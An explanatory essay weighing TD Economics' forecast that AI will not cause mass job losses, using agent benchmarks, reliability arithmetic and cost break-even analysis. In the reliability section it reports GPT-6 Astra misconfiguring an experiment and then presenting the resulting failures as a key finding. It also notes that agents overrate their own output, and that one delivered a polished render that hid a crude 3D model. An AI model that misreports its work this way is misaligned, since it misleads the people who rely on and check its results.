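# TD Economics' case that an AI job apocalypse is unlikely

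## What TD Economics said about AI and jobs

TD Economics, the research arm of Canada's TD Bank, considers it unlikely that artificial intelligence will replace workers en masse within a few years, an idea known as the "AI job apocalypse". In a study, two of its economists, Rannella Billy-Ochieng’ and Thomas Feltmate, say they expect gradual change in the labour market instead. They estimate that a worse outcome would raise the unemployment rate by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points by the early 2030s. The Canadian Press, Canada's national news agency, covered the study on 1 October 2026 in a brief wire story, *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns*.

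The economists were responding to fears about jobs raised by rapid advances in generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code). By the autumn of 2026 many experts shared those fears. In July hundreds of economists, along with computer scientists and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a four-sentence open letter organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab, according to The Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities.

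TD Asset Management, also part of TD Bank, took a much darker view. In *The Age of Autonomous Intelligence*, it argued that displaced workers cannot simply retrain when a machine does cognitive tasks better than someone with a PhD. It also repeated a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that half of all junior office jobs could disappear because of AI and that unemployment could reach 20%.

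TD Economics had already published two studies of AI and jobs in Canada that year. In January, Ercolao and Caranci (2026) compared Canadian and US employment in *Is Canada’s Labour Market Mirroring American’s AI Impact?* and concluded that AI did not appear to be a dominant force in Canada's labour market. In June, Billy-Ochieng’ (2026) argued in *Canadian Labour Market & Recession Risk in the Age of AI* that AI alone was unlikely to threaten workers immediately, and that the greater danger was its adoption during a recession. The TD report reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion and adds a list of what would have to happen for it to be wrong.

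### One job and its tasks

Economists who study AI and employment mostly start from tasks, the separate pieces of work within a job. A claims clerk at an insurance company, for example, enters the details of each new claim, checks whether the policy covers the damage, asks for missing receipts and works out the payment. She also sometimes notices a suspicious claim, and she takes calls from policyholders after events such as a kitchen fire. AI may be very good at some of these tasks and poor at others.

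A job's exposure is the degree to which AI could do its tasks or assist with them, so high exposure doesn't necessarily mean job losses. The clerk's data entry and policy checks are highly exposed, and the phone call is probably less so. Billy-Ochieng’ cites a Statistics Canada estimate that close to 60% of Canadian jobs have some exposure. The share is roughly 85% among people with at least a bachelor's degree and about 27% among people with trade or apprenticeship training.

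Whether AI puts a worker's job at risk depends on complementarity, the degree to which AI makes her more useful instead of replacing her. Suppose AI drafts an insurance clerk's letters, and she spends the time saved on disputed claims, which the company used to settle badly. She is then worth more to her employer. If AI settles the ordinary claims and the insurer has no other work for her, complementarity is low and her job is at risk.

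Ercolao and Caranci sort occupations by exposure to AI and complementarity with it, using a Statistics Canada classification that *Exposure to artificial intelligence in Canadian jobs* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2024) presented as experimental estimates. Engineers rate high on both measures. Administrative assistants and data entry workers are highly exposed with low complementarity, and a claims clerk would probably rate similarly. The sorting is imprecise for borderline occupations. Ercolao and Caranci's main text lists professional nursing occupations among the exposed and complementary ones, but an end note gives nursing as an example of low exposure.

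Displacement is the loss of a job because technology has taken over its work. A clerk laid off because her employer lost customers has not been displaced, although she may look the same in the unemployment figures. Technology can also reduce employment without layoffs. If an insurer stops replacing clerks who retire, no current employee loses a job, but the company doesn't hire applicants it otherwise would have.

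The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people working or looking for work) that has no job. A displaced clerk who looks for work counts as unemployed until she finds a job or gives up looking. The rate can therefore understate the damage, because it leaves out people who have given up.

### The three conditions

Billy-Ochieng’ and Feltmate argue that, to displace workers on a large scale, AI would have to perform tasks autonomously, be economically attractive to use, and spread rapidly across companies. They judge that these conditions are still difficult to meet.

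Autonomy means that the AI takes a claim from filing to payment without a person approving each step. An AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction is called an AI agent. If a clerk still has to review every decision, the insurer still needs clerks, though perhaps fewer. An attractive cost means that the AI is cheaper than the clerk for work of the same quality, after the insurer has paid for the software, connected it to its records and corrected its mistakes.

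Speed matters because labour markets can absorb gradual job losses. If one insurer automates its claims this year and another four years later, some clerks will retire in the meantime and others will move to a competitor or a different occupation. If every insurer automates within eighteen months, thousands of people with the same experience will apply for the same few openings.

The Canadian Press did not report the evidence behind the economists' judgement on each condition, but some of TD's earlier research offers mixed evidence. On autonomy, Billy-Ochieng’ in June sorted tasks by how much human involvement a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would need. About 10% were "quasi independent", meaning the AI could do them with minimal human involvement. Another 72.5% required some human collaboration with the AI, and the AI could not do the remaining 17.5%. These findings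 support the TD report's caution, at least for the models of that date.

In separate research, TD Economics described generative AI as spreading through the global economy faster than previous waves of technology, in months rather than years, helped by cheap tools and low upfront costs of experimenting. On that account, adoption, the third condition, looks like the easiest of the three to meet. But adoption can mean giving clerks a chatbot or handing the whole claims department over to AI, and only the second displaces people in large numbers.

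### How the conditions combine

If a job apocalypse requires all three conditions, the failure of any one would prevent it, so skeptics only have to rule out one. For example, cheap, fully autonomous AI would displace few people quickly if companies took fifteen years to install it. Rapid adoption would also displace few people if the AI still needed a clerk to work with it.

It is tempting to go further and conclude that three hurdles make the outcome very improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition has a 50% chance of holding by the early 2030s. If the three are independent, so that learning that one holds gives no clue about the others, the chance of all three is

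0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

But the conditions are probably not independent. AI that settles claims without a clerk saves a whole salary, where an assistant saves only part of one, so autonomy makes an attractive cost more likely. An attractive cost in turn gives every insurer a reason to buy, and gives the slower ones a reason to hurry once their competitors have cut their expenses. The general rule is to multiply the chance of autonomy by the chance of an attractive cost given autonomy, and then by the chance of rapid adoption given both. If the first is still 50% and the other two are 80%, the result is

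0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%.

Each condition can still have a 50% chance on its own, as long as an attractive cost and rapid adoption are correspondingly less likely when autonomy fails. If the three conditions always hold or fail together, the chance that all three hold is 50%.

Autonomy could also make an attractive cost less likely, perhaps because the most autonomous systems need so much computing power. If it cut the chance of an attractive cost to 20%, the chance of all three conditions holding would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8%. For three conditions that each have a 50% chance, the chance of all three holding can therefore be anywhere from zero to 50%. A forecast that the outcome is unlikely depends on how the conditions are linked as well as how likely each one is. A condition that fails in 2026 also blocks mass displacement only for as long as it keeps failing.

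A more basic objection is that AI may not need full autonomy to displace workers. If an insurer has ten clerks who each handle 100 claims a week, and an AI assistant raises that to 150, seven clerks can do the work of ten, even though a clerk still signs off every claim. Whether the other three lose their jobs depends on whether the insurer finds more claims to process or other work for them, not on whether the AI can handle a whole claim by itself.

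The TD report's argument works only if its condition refers to a much larger share of tasks than the tenth that Billy-Ochieng’ classed as quasi independent. The Canadian Press gave no threshold. A defender of the report could reply that the condition is about tasks, and that the AI in this office already does some of the clerks' tasks alone. But if that were enough, AI would already meet the condition for the quasi-independent tenth, and the condition could hardly be called difficult to achieve.

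Even meeting all three conditions would not guarantee high unemployment, because displaced clerks can find other jobs, including jobs that do not exist yet. Billy-Ochieng’ wrote in her June study that AI was already creating demand for new tasks even as some jobs disappeared.

### The evidence so far and the downside figure

Billy-Ochieng’ and Feltmate found little evidence of AI-related job disruption in the economy. They reported that the most visible signs were in industries more exposed to AI, such as data processing. This is consistent with the gradual change they expect, but also with the early stage of a larger disruption, because autonomous, affordable AI presumably becomes available first to companies in the most exposed industries.

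Weak employment in an industry highly exposed to AI is not, by itself, evidence that AI caused it. The Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, found that workers in highly exposed jobs already faced a higher risk of unemployment in 2015–19, before generative AI tools were widely used. It estimated that the difference in risk between full exposure and zero exposure was at most 1.9 percentage points.

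The economists treat the "AI job apocalypse thesis" as a risk rather than their base case, which is the outcome a forecaster considers most likely. In June, for instance, Billy-Ochieng’ gave modest near-term job growth as the base case for Canada. A downside scenario is a worse outcome that the forecaster considers possible but less likely than the base case. Neither term specifies a probability, so a downside scenario could have a 5% chance or a 40% chance.

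In the downside scenario, the unemployment rate rises by an additional 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points by the early 2030s. From a hypothetical 6%, it would reach 6.7% to 7.4%, far below Amodei's 20%. The increase would be painful for the people affected, but small for an "apocalypse". When Ercolao and Caranci wrote in January, Canada's rate had risen by roughly 1.5 points over about two years, which they attributed mainly to the business cycle.

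The Canadian Press story doesn't make clear whether the figure applies to the job apocalypse itself or to a milder disappointment. If it applies to the apocalypse, the economists must be assuming either that AI displaces fewer people than the name suggests or that most displaced workers find new work or stop looking fairly soon. If it applies to something milder, the story gave no estimate for mass displacement.

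The coverage also omits details that affect how far readers can rely on the figure. It does not specify how many jobs the economists assume AI would eliminate, how long displaced workers would search for work, or whether the rise is measured from today's unemployment rate or from the rate the economists expect in their base case. It also does not specify the country. TD Economics publishes on Canada, the United States and the world economy, and a rise of one percentage point means several times as many unemployed people in the United States as in Canada.

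The last is the probability. The middle of the range is a rise of about one percentage point in the unemployment rate. At a 5% probability, that adds 0.05 points to the expected rate, which is small enough for a planner to ignore, but at 40% it adds 0.4 points, which a finance ministry would want to budget for.

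## Whether AI can do the work without supervision

TD's most detailed figures on autonomy are from June, when Billy-Ochieng’ classed about 10% of tasks as quasi independent and 17.5% as beyond a large language model. The other 72.5% need a person and the model together. An infographic in her study splits these into tasks with high complementarity (30% of all tasks) and medium to high complementarity (42.5%).

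Billy-Ochieng’ credits her estimates of AI exposure to Statistics Canada, but neither her text nor her endnotes give a source, date or method for the task breakdown. A reader can't tell whether a task that takes five minutes a week counts as much as one that fills every morning, which model the breakdown refers to, or whether that model had any tools. Tools matter because a model in a chat window can only draft a letter to a policyholder, while the same model running as an agent with access to the insurer's software can also send the letter and update the file.

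TD published its estimates on 4 June 2026, and AI has improved since. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that the share coding agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. An AI company's research tasks are a poor sample of Canadian office work, so these figures can't replace TD's 10%, but they suggest that it is now too low for work done on a computer. The 17.5% may have changed less if it consists mostly of physical and face-to-face tasks.

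### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

Billy-Ochieng’ expects AI, for now, to change jobs more often than it removes them, because most tasks still need human judgement. Suppose a claims clerk spends 24 hours a week on data entry and routine policy checks, and 16 on phone calls, disputes and unusual claims. If an AI agent takes over the first 24 hours of work, the insurer still needs someone for the other 16.

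Those 16 hours also become the bottleneck. However fast the agent enters data, a disputed claim waits until the clerk has spoken to the policyholder. Even if the agent's share of the work took no time, the clerk could handle at most 2.5 times as many claims as before (40 divided by 16). As long as there are more claims to settle, her complementarity with AI is high.

But employers can regroup the leftover tasks into fewer jobs. Ten clerks with 16 hours of work a week each have enough for four full-time jobs between them. The insurer would need 2.5 times as many claims to keep all ten busy, which is hard to imagine within a few years. Billy-Ochieng’ herself expects companies to reorganise work around AI as it becomes more capable. She offers her breakdown of tasks as reassurance, but if the quasi-independent ones take up a tenth of all working hours, and every employer regroups perfectly,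 one job in ten disappears before counting any new work.

Real offices can't regroup work perfectly. A brokerage with a single clerk has nobody to merge her job with. Phone calls bunch up after a hailstorm, so an insurer staffed for an average week would leave customers waiting. A clerk may also recognise a suspicious claim because she has read thousands of ordinary ones, so taking away the routine work could make her worse at the rest. These obstacles probably matter least in large offices where many people do the same digital work. There, the bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt that the occupation will vanish, but it gives little reason to doubt that the occupation could shrink by half.

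### Reliability over many steps

An unsupervised agent has to get a whole piece of work right, and a long piece of work offers many chances to go wrong. Suppose that settling a claim takes 50 steps and that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all 50 right is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

At 99.9% per step, the chance is

0.999^50 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

An improvement that looks tiny for a single step therefore cuts the number of botched claims from 39 in 100 to 5. To botch only one claim in 100, the agent would have to make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps. The same arithmetic applies to people, so it is fairer to compare the agent's error rate with the clerk's than with zero. Still, if the insurer can't tell which five of the agent's 100 claims went wrong, it has to pay someone to check them all.

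The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but they probably cluster. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example from an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts (METR's usual number) would succeed on only one task in 64.

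METR's example concerns whole tasks, not steps within a task, but if steps behave similarly, the clustering helps an employer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of claims are ordinary and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right, while the other 2% are unusual and it gets only 55% of their steps right. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes about 93% of all claims correctly instead of 61%. The insurer could leave the ordinary claims to the agent and keep clerks for the unusual ones, provided it can tell them apart in advance.

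The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its errors is effectively 99.9% accurate per step. It is unclear how well current agents correct their own errors. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes agents in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* as too optimistic about their own output. It got better results by adding a second agent that inspects each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

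Some errors go uncorrected and affect later work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked AI models to do the work of Epoch AI, the research group that employs them and tracks AI progress. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could generate, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Any further work would have built on that mistake, so the simple calculation can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

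### Tests on whole pieces of work

Because step-by-step error rates are hard to interpret, tests that give an agent a complete assignment are better evidence. The Remote Labor Index is probably the closest to what TD means by autonomy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, assembled 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. The projects include architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI. An agent receives the client's brief and files and does the whole project alone. Human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

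At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score as 16.1%.) Fable 5 matched the professional on about 38 projects and fell short on about 200. Lack of time or software is probably not the main reason it fell short, since each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications.

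One failure shows why a client would still want a person to check the work. The project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety couldn't rely on another AI to inspect the work either. It built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Spotting the mismatch in the bathroom project requires opening the 3D file and examining it, and agents are still bad at operating the software for that.

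Freelance projects leave out much of what an employee does. They come with a clear brief and a defined end, whereas a claims clerk has to work out which of her manager's requests is urgent and remember what she promised a policyholder last month. The index could also understate what AI can do in ordinary offices, because many of its projects involve design, audio or video. An agent that can't produce a convincing engagement ring in 3D may still be good at checking an insurance policy. The July scores also predate Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

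OpenAI's GDPval test selects fields of work by their weight in the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because AI's impact is concentrated in a few areas. They built a rival test around fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. They may be right for tracking the most advanced models, but a broad sample is more useful for judging the risk of mass displacement, because few people work in fields like chip design.

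GDPval has a different weakness for this purpose, which is that its tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained. Brand and Burnham (2026) reached this conclusion about GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end. Someone still has to turn disorganized emails and half-finished files into a well-defined task, which is a good part of the work in many jobs.

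METR's test produces the most impressive numbers. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task took humans. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run unattended.

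In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the estimated task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short.

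The same proportional increase in the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

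METR warns that a horizon of one week still doesn't mean that AI can do a week of someone's job. It measures a task's length by how long people new to the project take, and an experienced employee would often be faster. Its tasks have clear criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

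The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for its freelance projects but gave up because agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Agents still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon for software is therefore a poor guide to how AI would perform in a claims department, where the work may be easier or harder for AI for reasons unrelated to how long it takes.

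OpenAI's results on its own research tasks give some idea of the gap between METR's tests and real work. An agent that can manage a week-long task half the time on METR's test should rarely fail at a task of two to four hours, yet OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of those without help. Using a stricter 80% success rate, the author and investor Ramez Naam estimated that agents could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, according to Faisal. He found that extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they are one investor's calculation, but OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

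In a small test in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its employees' own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

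Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led its index of general AI capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. This test is the most recent and the closest to what an employer would want to know. But Epoch is a single research organisation with demanding standards, and a company that needs routine reports might accept less. The test also covers only a handful of assignments and leaves out the meetings and chance conversations in which employees learn what to work on.

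### What AI could do alone by December 2026

AI had come closest to meeting TD's condition in digital work that has a clear goal and results that can be checked quickly. Developers can train models on such work by rewarding correct answers automatically. This is much harder for work where success is vague or takes months to show. METR's November update included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's staff found none of them useful. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR had only a few tasks like this, so it is hard to tell how fast AI is improving at them.

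Even within computing, agents' success rates vary by task. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed without help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), but only 25% of tasks that involve writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. An employer who knows only that AI is "good at coding" can't tell which of these tasks it could safely leave to an agent.

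At Epoch, AI did become able to do one task without supervision. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. As far as the account goes, nobody there lost a job as a result, but someone has less to do. AI will probably reach this point in most offices one task at a time, so employers will face the question of regrouping tasks long before AI can do any job from start to finish.

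AI can do a lot of longer and less routine work under supervision. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's agents as an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. In November, OpenAI maintained that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If OpenAI still needs people despite its exceptional access to AI and strong incentive to automate, an insurer very likely does too.

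Most jobs also include work that none of these tests covers. The management scholar Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) points out that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He also finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. This makes it harder for an employer to know in advance where the model can work without supervision.

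TD's economists were therefore right that autonomy was still a hard condition to meet in 2026, if it means AI doing most tasks in most jobs. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months, so a breakdown from June is already a doubtful guide to what agents could do in December. The condition also looks much easier to meet if AI only has to take over enough routine tasks for a large employer to regroup the rest. None of the tests covers insurance claims, but data entry and standard policy checks resemble the work that agents do well. An insurer could probably have left much of that work to agents by the end of the year and kept a smaller team of clerks for disputes and phone calls.

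## Whether AI costs less than the workers it would replace

TD's second condition holds for a task if AI remains cheaper than the worker after the employer has paid for set-up, checking and corrections.

### The break-even rule

AI pays for itself on a task when

cost of the AI run + checking + redoing failures + (set-up ÷ number of uses) < labour cost of the task.

The AI run is one attempt at the task. Set-up is a one-time expense, so it adds little to the cost of each use if the task comes up often. The labour cost is the worker's wage plus benefits and payroll taxes.

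Suppose a task takes a claims clerk an hour, which costs the insurer $40. An AI run costs $3, and the clerk needs 15 minutes ($10) to check the result. One run in five is so poor that she has to do the task by hand, which adds an average of $8 per task (20% of $40). The total before set-up costs is $21, a little over half of what the insurer pays now.

A second task also takes an hour by hand, but checking the AI's work takes 30 minutes, and the clerk has to redo 40% of the runs.

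| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI run | $3 | $3 |
| Checking | $10 (15 minutes) | $20 (30 minutes) |
| Redoing failures, on average | $8 (12 minutes) | $16 (24 minutes) |
| Total before set-up | $21 | $39 |
| Saving per task | $19 | $1 |
| Human work left, out of 60 minutes | 27 minutes | 54 minutes |

Making the model free would save only $3 more, and the hard task would still cost $36. Halving the checking time would save $10, and halving the failures would save $8. Supervision therefore affects the task's cost much more than the price of AI does, at least when a run costs a few dollars.

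The insurer pays $3 to free up 33 minutes of the clerk's time on the easy task, worth $22. On the hard task, the same $3 frees up six minutes, worth $4. If the clerk's time cost less than $30 an hour, using AI on the hard task would lose money, but using it on the easy task would save money even at $6 an hour. Other things being equal, employers gain most by automating the work of people whose time is expensive.

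The table also shows how many people the insurer needs. If ten clerks did only the easy task, AI would leave enough work for four and a half of them, even with a person checking every result. With the hard task, there would be enough work for nine. But the insurer gets no benefit from the saved time until it cuts paid hours or gives the clerks other work. Until then, it pays the same wages as before, plus $3 per task.

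Set-up costs widen the gap between the two tasks. If connecting the agent costs $95,000, the insurer recovers the money after 5,000 easy tasks or 95,000 hard ones. Ten clerks, each working 2,000 hours a year at their old pace of one task an hour, would take three months to do 5,000 tasks and nearly five years to do 95,000. By then, the insurer would probably have replaced the software.

The rule assumes that checking catches every failure. If the check misses one bad result in 100 tasks and the insurer pays $2,000 it doesn't owe, the average loss is $20 per task, which cancels the saving on the easy task. Only the AI's additional errors count, because clerks also pay claims they shouldn't. But on the easy task, where one run in five fails, skipping the check saves money as long as fixing a failure later costs less than $90. An employer may therefore let AI work unsupervised because its errors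 are cheap to fix, even if it is not very reliable.

### What MIT researchers found for computer vision

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to apply such a rule to a whole economy, predates today's agents. It estimates which tasks American companies would find worth automating with computer vision, software that interprets images. In its example, a small bakery employs five bakers on $48,000 a year each, and checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6% of their duties. Automating that task could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a camera system trained to recognise bad food.

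To make the same calculation for the United States, the researchers searched a Department of Labor database of occupations and identified 420 tasks that computer vision could do, such as checking that trays contain the right items. They surveyed people familiar with each job about how accurate a system would have to be, then used the answers to estimate the cost of building such a system and running it for five years. They estimated that engineering alone would cost about $1.8 million up front and $243,000 a year for maintenance, excluding data and computing. They then compared the total cost with what each company pays people to do the task.

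Tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for vision work passed the test. The share rose to only 49% when the study assumed that data and computing were free and a small engineering team was the only expense. Even that system costs about $720,000 over five years at the study's discount rate, so a bakery would need about 55 bakers on those salaries to recover the money. Most companies have too few people doing any one task to do so. Svanberg and colleagues found that the cost of a system has to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise in a straight line.

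In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the researchers expect automation to affect jobs in two phases. The first is disruptive because companies automate the tasks that are already worth automating. The roll-out then slows because automating the remaining tasks requires much cheaper AI or a new way of selling it.

Language models are already sold in the new way. The 2024 estimate assumes that each company builds its own system, but an insurer today rents a general model that millions of others also use. In a successor study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) also looked at computer vision but let companies choose how much of a task to automate. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy, so a company may prefer to stop at good accuracy and leave the difficult cases to people.

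When each company builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, and full automation is worthwhile for only 2.4%. (The two studies use different cost models, so the drop from 23% doesn't mean that AI became more expensive.) If all companies in a narrowly defined industry use the same system, the 10.8% rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy uses one system, it rises to 99.6%, nearly all of it full automation.

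Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a step toward full automation. Their results support this for systems that a single company builds for itself. They suggest the opposite for a system that everyone shares, because only about 4% of the pay goes to tasks that would be partly automated.

Language models are closer to the shared case, but an insurer still has to connect the model to its own files, test it on its own policies and pay its own clerks to check the results. Li and colleagues treat a single system for the whole economy as an upper bound. Even then, they estimate, computer vision could profitably take over work that accounts for less than 4% of all American pay, because most work isn't visual. They expect the same logic to hold for language models but leave the measurement to future work, so there is still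 no equivalent of the 23% figure for office work, the main subject of the job apocalypse debate.

### Falling prices and growing bills

The price of AI is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

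How fast AI prices fall depends on what is measured and when. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-like puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and two years later the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work with a wider range, from about 3-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems to almost 25-fold on another. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

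Even the full 13-fold decline would save the insurer little. It would cut the price of a run from $3 to 23 cents, but the cost of the easy task would fall only from $21 to about $18. Lower prices would matter more for long assignments where an agent costs hundreds of dollars to run, if the result is quick to check.

A lower price for the same score also doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because employers tend to switch to better models and give them longer work. If next year's agent does ten times as much computing per claim, because it rereads the file at every step and reviews its own decision, a 13-fold fall in price cuts the cost of a run only from $3 to about $2.30. The run could still be good value if the extra computing makes the agent more reliable, since the clerk would have less to redo.

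In 2026 AI bills grew large enough that companies began to curb use. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that the businesses most committed to AI were spending around $7,500 per employee a month. That is about $90,000 a year, more than the $80,000 cost of the clerk in the example. Uber limited employees to $1,500 a month soon after one of its executives complained that the productivity gains weren't clear enough to justify the expense. According to Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, Meta and AT&T also capped their employees' use, and Amazon dropped a leaderboard that ranked employees by how much AI they used.

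Companies continued to tighten AI spending in the autumn. *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily AI budgets from $300 to $200 in October, although it was expanding its use of AI at work. *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (Hale, 2026) described the consulting firm's $29 monthly allowance for Anthropic's Claude as a limit. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and called the $29 an illustration of one part of its funding approach, according to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026). Under the leaked memo, anything above that amount would be charged to a project budget, with authorisation, so in effect a manager has to decide whether the extra AI is worth its price.

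These limits mostly apply to employees who use AI as an assistant, often programmers who leave agents running on open-ended work, so they don't prove that AI costs more than people. Apple's reduced budget still allows an engineer about $50,000 of AI over 250 working days, on top of a salary. A company that permits this presumably believes that AI makes its engineers more productive, and wants to stop paying for the least useful AI work.

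The cost of using AI for the clerk's routine work would fall comfortably under most of the caps. If each easy task takes her 27 minutes, she can complete about 355 in a 160-hour month. At $3 a run, AI would cost about $1,070 for the same tasks, well below Uber's limit. Only an allowance like Accenture's $29 would be too small, since it covers fewer than ten runs.

High AI bills can even add to the pressure on jobs. *The AI Shock*, a study from Scotiabank's economics department (Lalonde, Gervais and Omran, 2026), describes two ways companies might react to the cost of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies usually charge for. Disappointed companies may adopt AI more slowly or switch to cheaper models. But if the gains are large enough to justify the expense, companies have a stronger incentive to replace labour with AI. Few employers can add $90,000 a year to the cost of each employee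 without seeking savings elsewhere, and payroll is an obvious place to find them.

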